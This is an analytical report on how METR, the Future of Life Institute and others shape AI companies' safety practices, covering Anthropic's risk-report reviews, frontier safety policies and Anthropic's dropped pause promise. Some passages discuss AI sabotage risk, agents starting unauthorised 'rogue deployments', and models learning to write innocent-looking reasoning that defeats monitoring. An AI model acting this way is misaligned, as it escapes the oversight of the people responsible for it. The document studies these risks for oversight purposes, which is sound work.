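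Meanwhile, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Anthropic still kept its C+ and first place in the Index. The Index may have slowed the retreat, but it didn't prevent it.

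The survey offers the best case for some influence, because companies that answer it disclose details about whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use that they might otherwise keep to themselves. Even this effect is fragile, since xAI did not answer in 2026, for the first time since the Index began.

Critics have questioned what the grades mean. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use, because they mix technical tests with governance and transparency. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that Anthropic came first even though the reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Because the overall grade is an average, good documentation in some areas can offset a grave failing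 in another.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing more, even if its safety practices stay the same. Grades are also hard to compare across editions. The 2026 edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a lower grade may partly reflect a harder test. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud can't mean much, because it comes from a handful of experts whose individual grades are confidential.

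The Future of Life Institute, which produces the Index, runs campaigns as well as research, and its home page urges visitors to take action. One indicator in the Index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which measures agreement with a political demand more than safety practice. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and most are academics, but one of the seven leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. These links to campaigning don't make the grades wrong, but they make it easy for an executive who dislikes the grades to dismiss them.

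### The case for advocacy and the case for restraint

Advocates of a more forceful style can argue that companies often already know the findings in a report. Among the American cities that DellaVigna and colleagues followed, the strength of the evidence for a tested change did little to predict whether a city adopted it. If an AI company lacks the will to act, another careful measurement won't change that, but public criticism puts pressure on it to act. AI companies also promote their own products and policies energetically, so a research body that only presents data may leave the persuading to them.

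Persuasion works almost as well for people who are wrong. In the experiments by Thaler and colleagues, receivers who knew that a sender wanted to sway them still didn't correct for it enough. If an organisation that set out to alarm people about AI had run METR's trial, it would have had a strong reason to hide the slowdown, and its readers would have had no way of knowing. Company staff who catch an advocacy organisation hiding a result once may ignore its accurate findings too.

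METR accepts that "advocacy-shaped" communication can have a place, but it generally puts accuracy and rigour first, even when this reduces its influence. It tries not to chase clicks, and it avoids building tests that would provoke strong emotions but that it considers meaningless. It wants its research to convince its own staff and an informed sceptic. The benefit may come later, after a serious accident, when governments and companies will need an account of what happened that both can accept. An organisation known for campaigning would struggle to provide one.

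But earlier pressure might have prevented the accident. Restraint also leaves others to interpret the findings, including companies that may quote a cautious report as reassurance. And no presentation is entirely neutral. METR's staff had to judge which true statement mattered most when they chose their headline.

Whether research should inform or persuade depends largely on why a company isn't acting. An engineer who doesn't know whether a biology test is reliable needs accurate information, and a campaign would only get in the way. The executives who weakened their promises to pause knew what they were giving up, so they would probably have learned little from a better measurement. Different organisations can do the two jobs, and to some extent they already do. The Index, for example, draws on benchmarks from Stanford and on an analysis of safety frameworks by the nonprofit SaferAI. Even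 campaigners therefore have a reason to want some research bodies to stay out of campaigning, because a scorecard is easier to dismiss if the people who supplied its measurements were also trying to persuade.

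## Private briefings, drafts and confidential reviews

A published report must leave out anything its authors promised to keep confidential, and it often appears after a company has made the relevant decision. Research bodies therefore also approach companies privately. In a briefing, they present findings or advice to chosen recipients, usually before publication. They also send companies early drafts, report flaws, and review unreleased company documents.

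The most obvious advantage of working privately is access to secrets. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish all the information behind its safety decisions because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But Anthropic can show it to a few outsiders who agree to keep it confidential. They can then question the underlying figures, while the public sees only a summary.

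Private advice can also arrive while the company is still deciding, as it did in the gpt-oss review, and it lets a company change course without embarrassment. An executive who reverses a decision after public criticism seems to admit that the critics were right, which is a reason to defend a weak position. If the same criticism comes in a private document, the company can correct the mistake and publish only the corrected version. One can only guess how often privacy makes this difference inside AI companies, and when it does, the public may never learn of the mistake.

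### The safe-harbour draft

In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers asked AI companies to protect outsiders who test their models in good faith. They explained the problem in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Researchers often test a chatbot's safeguards by trying to make it produce something its rules forbid. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited this, so a researcher who found a weakness risked losing their account or being sued.

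The researchers wanted AI companies to make two voluntary promises. Under a "legal safe harbor", a company would not sue researchers who followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a "technical safe harbor", it would not suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because many researchers depend on the same accounts for other work, and the risk of losing access may deter them from looking for vulnerabilities.

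OpenAI responded to an early draft. The company already gave some legal protection to people who looked for conventional security holes, such as ways into other users' accounts. According to the authors, the draft led OpenAI to extend this protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". They don't claim that OpenAI accepted the whole proposal. They write that some ambiguity remained about what the protection covered, and they don't mention any promise about account suspensions.

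Anyone could check whether OpenAI's published rules had changed, but the reason for the change is less certain. The only evidence is half a sentence from the authors, who had an interest in showing that their proposal worked and quote nobody from OpenAI. Still, they made a specific claim in public, and OpenAI could easily have contradicted it. OpenAI had another reason to act, because the authors were about to publish a table comparing the companies' policies. If OpenAI wanted a better entry in the table, the private draft worked partly because publication was coming.

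### Reporting flaws to developers

A year later, Longpre, Appel and 32 others wrote a broader proposal. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* argues that many researchers who find a flaw in an AI system don't report it, because they lack legal protection and don't know whom to tell. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw often exists in similar systems from other companies.

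The proposed process borrows from software security, where researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it. The researcher first fills in a standard form, identifying the system, describing the flaw and how to reproduce it, and naming the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns the system's answers, the researcher should also report how often the bad answers appear.

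The developer would receive the form through a dedicated page that accepts anonymous reports and lets both sides discuss the repair. Many companies offered only an email address. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass the report to everyone else who might need to act, including rival developers, firms that build apps on the model, and government agencies. It would inform the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

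The delay gives developers time to protect their users before attackers can read about the flaw. It also limits how long a company can keep the flaw secret. With ordinary private advice, a company can often ignore a warning and expect nobody to hear of it. Under this proposal, it would know from the start that the flaw would eventually become public, unless it persuaded the center to wait.

The proposal's effect is unclear, since there seems to be no public record of the center opening or of a company crediting the proposal with a change to its rules. Even if a company now pays people to report safety flaws, that would be weak evidence of the proposal's influence, because OpenAI, Google and Meta already paid for reports of security flaws in 2024 and might have widened those schemes anyway. The center is also of little use until several rival companies agree to share reports through it, whereas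 OpenAI could act on the safe-harbour proposal alone by changing its own rules.

### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

The best-documented private advice concerns Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company explains how dangerous it believes its models are and why. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time, METR saw non-public material and then published its conclusions.

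The first review, which took about ten weeks, examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft on 20 August 2025 and joined the team in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example, that no training had quietly reduced the models' abilities in the areas under test, and then asked for more evidence on five points. To check for misrepresentations, METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it completed only one interview before publication.

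One item on the checklist led to a correction. METR wanted to know whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic reads that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and such pressure can make it less reliable. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report.

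This is stronger evidence of influence than the gpt-oss counts, because Anthropic had already given its answer and changed it only after METR pressed for more. The account comes from METR, but Anthropic read it before publication and made no changes.

Anthropic also dealt with many of METR's other criticisms. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so METR must have removed more than 11 of the original 23. It does not say how many of these Anthropic's answers persuaded it to withdraw. METR ultimately agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

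In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company says that drafting the report and working with its reviewers led it to revise its ideas of how models could cause harm and supported changes in its practice. METR and an internal Anthropic team each reviewed the report, and Anthropic credits the process as a whole, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from METR.

### The survey of 16 employees

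When Anthropic corrects a draft in response to a review, readers of the final report can't see what was wrong with the original. METR partly solved this problem in March 2026 by publishing its reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the original of 11 February and a revision of 3 March. It told readers to prefer its review of the original. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

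METR did the same in May with a much more critical review. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

The problem was mainly the evidence. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mostly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee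 who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

Anthropic reported: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Five of the 16 participants had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, but apparently not the people whose answers implied less risk. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR thought that employees might feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than in a survey, although it had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR's own trial with software developers had also made it doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their work.

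METR also objected that Anthropic's argument treated the full automation of research as the danger to rule out. METR said that AI could lead to the same risks by speeding up research enormously, even if people still chose its direction.

If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky field of science. A company could reasonably cite the last line of the review as confirmation of its assessment, but this would leave out the fact that METR had to find much of the proof elsewhere.

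### What Anthropic changed afterwards

METR began the review on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and followed with a draft on 14 April. Anthropic had more than six weeks to respond before the review appeared on 8 May. METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the Risk Report. These would make clear that a respondent had never directly answered the question and add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements, as in the survey.

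Both corrections would make the report more accurate without improving its evidence. METR expected Anthropic to make them, so it dropped one significant and one minor issue from its updated review and kept the rest. Expected changes are weaker evidence than changes Anthropic had already made. The more demanding recommendations were for future surveys, which METR wanted to have more participants, neutral wording, and an answer option for people who put the chance below 1%.

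Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, addressed the speed of research more directly. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's later findings, Luisa Rodriguez says that Anthropic has set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its internal AI work much more closely. In the August report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the threshold.

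The new focus is consistent with METR's objection in May, but METR may not have caused it. Anthropic was already monitoring for signs of acceleration when it wrote the February report, and had shared some results with METR. Anthropic's staff may have reached the same view on their own as their tools improved.

METR then published two reviews of different sections of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on the company's internal version of the report. After Anthropic commented on their draft, they made minor changes but kept their conclusions.

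The November review went much deeper. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the people who build its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

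The public report's wording was probably accurate, but it made the threshold look further away than Anthropic privately believed, and readers had no way of knowing this. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was possible.

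Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day the review appeared. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. At that stage Anthropic had also committed to unspecified new safety measures, but it had not said that it had crossed the threshold.

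SecureBio, another reviewer alongside METR, is examining the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. However, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### Private reports to four companies and one to the public

When a research body reviews a single company, everyone knows which company the criticism concerns. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the idea of combining assessments of individual companies into public reports on the whole industry. METR tried a design based on it in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

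For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

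The companies had no right to approve the public report, unlike OpenAI in the gpt-oss review. METR sent them a draft as notice one week before the planned publication date and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

This design lets a research body speak frankly to each company and still tell the public something about all of them. It may also make companies more willing to share bad news, because readers can't easily trace a finding to one company. But each company could also leave the pilot without any announcement until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when it saw its private report.

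METR also admits that wanting to keep good working relationships affected its decisions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful author might drop a weak claim anyway. But the public can't check those decisions without seeing the four private reports. It also can't find out what METR told each company or whether the company acted on it.

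### Do briefings change decisions?

Hjort and colleagues ran two controlled experiments in local government. In one, briefings made Brazilian municipalities more likely to adopt taxpayer reminder letters. In the other, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of research, valued studies with larger samples more highly, and changed their beliefs when they heard the results. So busy politicians can want evidence, understand it and act on it after brief contact.

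The American cities that DellaVigna and colleagues followed are a less encouraging case. The trials they took part in gave them evidence about their own letters and residents, but they left most of the tested changes unused. If cities often fail to act on evidence they helped to produce, an AI company may well fail to act on advice from outsiders.

These numbers don't measure how often AI companies follow private advice. A reminder letter is cheap and brings in money, whereas a company that delays a model can lose customers and be overtaken by a rival. The mayors were also learning something new, but an AI company usually knows more about its model than the people briefing it. AI companies supplied much of the information in METR's reviews, and they get back a second opinion on what that information means.

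Often only the AI company knows whether it followed private advice, and companies that invite criticism are probably the most willing to act on it. The known cases may therefore make such advice look more effective than it usually is.

Still, advice to AI companies may be easier to adopt when it fits into existing work, as it was in the American cities. Anthropic was already writing its risk reports when METR commented on them, so correcting a sentence took little effort. A better survey would have needed new questions and more employees' time, and METR could only recommend it for the future. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a research body that wants its advice used would do well to find out what the company is already drafting.

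### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders know about the problems with Anthropic's survey only because METR published its review. Anthropic had the right to veto both that review and the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but didn't veto either. If a company did block a review, the public might never know it existed. Published reviews may therefore underrepresent the ones companies would find most damaging.

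Publishing a reviewer's conclusions without the evidence is only a partial solution. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this is a serious weakness in AI safety because the science is young and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same secret data. If only one of them sees it, other researchers can't point out mistakes or use the case to develop better standards.

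It is even harder to find out about advice that a company ignored. Suppose a research body privately warns a company that a safeguard is too weak, and the company releases the model anyway. The researchers can stay silent and hope the company listens next time, or they can publish the warning, if their contract allows it, and risk losing the access that let them discover the problem. Unless they speak out, the model's users won't know about the warning.

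## How a research proposal becomes an industry norm

Most advice from research bodies concerns one company or one model, but occasionally a proposal spreads so widely that even companies that never spoke to the researchers follow it. The best example is the frontier safety policy, which a small nonprofit worked out in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies and a California law required large developers to have one. Two months later Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The significance of that reversal depends on whether the promise had ever become a norm.

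### What makes a practice a norm

People often call any common practice a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, gives a stricter definition. Take a rule for situations in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. The rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs:

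- Enough other people follow the rule (an empirical expectation).
- Enough other people expect them to follow it, and may reward or punish them (a normative expectation).

Following a norm often means giving something up, so people may stop wanting to do it if they no longer believe others do. A norm can exist even when hardly anyone obeys it, as long as enough people would obey if they expected others to.

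Suppose every AI company tests its models for help with biological weapons before release. The testing is a habit if each company would do it regardless of what its rivals did. It is a norm if executives are tempted to skip the tests but run them partly because rivals do and they expect criticism if they don't. A promise differs from both because a company can bind itself with one even if nobody else makes a similar promise. Companies adopt a technical standard, such as a fixed way of scoring a test, mainly so that their results can be compared or their products work together. People enforce a norm through gossip, open criticism or exclusion, rather than through the formal penalties that a law carries.

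Bicchieri wrote about people, and a company's expectations are those of its executives and staff. Only a handful of companies lead in AI, so one company's defection can change what all the others expect.

Political scientists describe how norms spread between countries as a life cycle with three stages. During emergence, a few committed people try to persuade others to adopt a new rule. If they win over a critical mass, a cascade follows, in which others adopt the rule through imitation or in response to praise and criticism. In the last stage, internalisation, the rule becomes so ordinary that people follow it almost automatically and no longer debate it. Many proposed norms never reach this last stage.

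Women's suffrage fits this pattern well. The first twenty countries took from 1848 to 1930 to adopt it, always under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, some without any such pressure. Studies of countries have found that cascades rarely begin before about a third of countries have adopted the norm. Which countries adopt it also matters. For example, a ban on landmines achieves little if the countries that make them don't join.

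### A proposal and its first adopter

ARC Evals, as METR was then called, named its idea the responsible scaling policy. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices* defined this as a document in which a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections. The developer also states when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models, or making them more capable, until those protections improved. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also called for accountability, with outsiders able to notice if a developer breaks its commitments, third parties given opportunities to criticise, and no rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

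Although Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared, METR (then called ARC Evals) had already been consulting several parties privately. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea.

In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its own approach. It also thanked ARC Evals for expertise that helped it develop the commitments, particularly on tests of whether a model can act autonomously. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Anthropic named its source when it adopted the practice and said which part the advice had affected. But it doesn't show what Anthropic would have written without ARC Evals,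 and crediting an outside expert also makes a new policy look better.

Governments were also pushing for such policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for them and said that the company wanted all frontier developers to adopt them. Anthropic might therefore have published a safety policy that autumn anyway, though perhaps one with less emphasis on autonomy.

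### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Anthropic (2026) believes its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

By December 2025, twelve of those twenty signatories had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published something, but not in the intended form. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

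METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published policies. It began as a report in August 2024, and the December 2025 edition counts how many policies contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
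| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine elements, while Cohere had only four. The elements that every company included are among the easiest to promise. A policy counts as including accountability if the company says it intends to set up oversight, and any company can promise to update a document. Only eight policies contained a condition under which the company would stop developing a model, the commitment that could cost it most. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no such condition.

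Even policies with the same elements can cover different dangers. Most companies concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Cohere's framework covers malware and child sexual exploitation, as well as insecure code and discriminatory outcomes. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it considers them more flexible. The whole industry has safety policies, but companies have not agreed on what a policy must contain.

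The spread still looks like a cascade, since well over a third of the Seoul signatories now have a policy. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, which train some of the strongest Chinese models, are not among the twelve or the signatories, and counting them would make adoption look less complete. Their absence also weakens the expectation that competitors will accept the same burdens, and a norm can't survive without that expectation.

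It is harder to show that research bodies caused this spread than that they influenced Anthropic. METR's *Published company policies* offers example drafts and help to developers considering their own policy. METR's comparisons probably help too, because they show a company's staff what rivals have promised and what their own policy lacks. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If so, METR influenced most of them indirectly, through Anthropic. The governments behind the Seoul summit also gave companies a public occasion to commit, and few large developers would have wanted to be missing from the list.

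### From company policies to law

Formal rules make norms clearer by stating what counts as a violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does this for capability thresholds. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they have to say in advance what would count as more dangerous.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each developer must explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it judges whether a model has crossed them, but the law lets it choose its own approach. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish such a framework.

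Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Anthropic says more cautiously that the principles behind the frameworks "helped to inform" early AI policy. Some influence is very likely, since legislators required the same kind of document that companies were already publishing. But neither account shows who brought the idea to a particular legislator, or whether METR's version mattered separately from Anthropic's.

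Karnofsky's explanation, drawn from his own policy discussions, is that officials care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the AI industry, so they find it much easier to require something that companies already do. By persuading companies first, a research body can show officials that a practice is feasible. In Karnofsky's view, the most promising laws mostly require companies to have a policy, and none has come close to requiring them to pause under certain conditions. No company had ever paused under its policy, so legislators had no working example to copy.

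### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy was a commitment to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026.

The company now divides its safeguards into those it will apply whatever its competitors do and those it recommends to the whole industry. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons but moved some stronger ones, such as security against theft by governments, to the list of recommendations. It promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals it will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It will also try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

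Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Even an extensive laboratory trial had given ambiguous results. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

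Competition was the main reason Anthropic gave publicly. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This is almost exactly Bicchieri's conditional preference. The company would pause if it expected its rivals to do the same, but it did not expect that.

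The promise had always been conditional. In its original proposal, METR suggested that a developer could include an exception allowing it to continue its own work if other companies' work created unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". The second version widened it to cover cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

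The pause could be an industry norm only if enough companies were willing to stop when they expected others to stop. Karnofsky doubts that they were. He believes no such policy would make a frontier company pause alone for long, and that some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He was defending a decision he had led, so he had reason to describe the old promise as unrealistic. But other companies' behaviour gives little reason to think he was wrong. The reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped similar promises.

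Outsiders nevertheless reacted as if Anthropic had broken a rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some concluded that such commitments are worthless. Anthropic published a long justification, and Karnofsky added a much longer one. Anthropic probably would not have explained itself at such length if it thought nobody expected it to pause. People outside the companies evidently held the normative expectation that a developer should pause, but the companies lacked the empirical expectation that the others would.

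The pause promise therefore appeared in several policies, but the industry never internalised it, and Anthropic probably did not either. Anthropic internalised other parts of its policy more fully. To meet its own standard, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse in this area without a policy very like this one. The classifiers needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, including staff who dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. A public goal backed by the leadership made it harder for any of them to treat the work as optional.

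Anthropic switched on these protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It kept them when it dropped its promise to pause. Karnofsky also describes a smaller change: when someone at the company proposes weakening a safeguard, colleagues point out that they would have to explain it in the next public report. This is closer to internalisation than the promise to pause was, though the evidence comes from one senior employee.

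The same account shows how influence can go wrong. METR and Karnofsky derived the original commitments from what would keep risk low, and Karnofsky assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't achieve. He says the policy then pushed Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, perhaps instead of doing duller security work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. It also gave staff a strong reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had would have forced a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt this pressure.

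People still disagree about whether the new version is better. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but became more positive, because they think it is better to admit constraints than to leave in place a promise that the company won't honour. They also like the Risk Reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. But they doubt that a report admitting high risk would alarm governments as much as a pause would, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. The revision meets METR's 2023 standard for changing a policy fairly well, since Karnofsky had argued for it for about a year and both he and the company explained it publicly. Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since, which suggests that even the first company to adopt such a policy has not settled on what it should contain.

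### The advice not to train on visible reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. Some researchers therefore recommend that companies avoid rewarding or punishing this reasoning during training.

In March 2025, METR published a post called *Why it's good for AI reasoning to be legible and faithful*. The same month, OpenAI researchers warned developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. A company that follows this advice today could have taken it from either source or worked it out from its own experiments, so the dates alone are not enough to credit METR with the practice.

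It is also difficult to tell which companies follow the advice. None of the nine elements in METR's comparison covers training on reasoning. Anthropic's correction to its 2025 sabotage report suggests that Anthropic accepts the principle, but also that a company can depart from it without realising. A statement from OpenAI or Google that it follows the advice would therefore mean little unless the company explained which parts of training had access to the reasoning and let an outsider check.

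Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour can last a long time because nobody sees the violations, and then collapse quickly once people learn how common they are. Training is private in this sense. If companies believed their rivals were secretly training on reasoning to get better results, they would have less reason to avoid doing so.

### Companies write norms for their own assessors

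AI companies also propose norms. In 2025, their association, the Frontier Model Forum, published a report on how its members use third-party assessments. The report's terms may well shape what companies regard as normal when an outside evaluator asks for access.

The report describes three purposes for outside assessment. An assessor may confirm a company's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its argument that a model is safe. An assessor may instead test the company's conclusion using different methods, such as trying to break through the model's safeguards. Or an assessor may provide extra staff or specialist knowledge that the company needs to design or run tests, and need not judge its safety claims.

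When a company says that outsiders took part in its testing, it could mean any of the three. The Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can miss mistakes that appear only when someone runs the tests, and that a review of documents may show how a safeguard was supposed to work, which can differ from how it performs.

The report leaves most of the important decisions to the companies. Forum members use outside assessments "where appropriate", and choose the timing and depth they expect to be most informative. The assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. The Forum says the report mainly describes current practices and does not prescribe standards, which it says do not yet exist. The report also leaves out broader audits, so it contains little about how outsiders might check a company's management or its compliance with the law.

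Some of this caution is sensible, because few organisations can do the work securely, companies' models differ, and a rigid rule could waste the time of scarce experts on models that pose little danger. But a company can't violate a rule that applies only where it considers the rule appropriate, so a rival or journalist who wanted to criticise a developer for skipping an assessment would find nothing in the report to cite.

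Even a descriptive report can affect expectations, though. If companies learn that their rivals mostly invite outsiders to review methods, they may start to see requests to examine management decisions as excessive. Research bodies that want deeper assessments would therefore benefit from publishing their own account of normal practice, as METR did with safety policies, before the companies' account becomes the usual reference.

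### Do voluntary norms hold back laws?

Voluntary policies might make legislation less likely, because a government that sees twelve companies with published safety policies may conclude that the industry is already handling the problem. When METR and others were promoting these policies in 2023, critics also complained that supporters defended an ideal version while companies were free to publish much weaker ones. A company could then benefit from the ideal version's reputation without meeting its requirements.

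California, New York and the European Union did act, however, and their rules resemble the voluntary policies companies were already publishing. Karnofsky says he hoped for this in 2023. He thought the policies would serve as a minimum if politicians wanted strong rules, and might be the best available if they did not.

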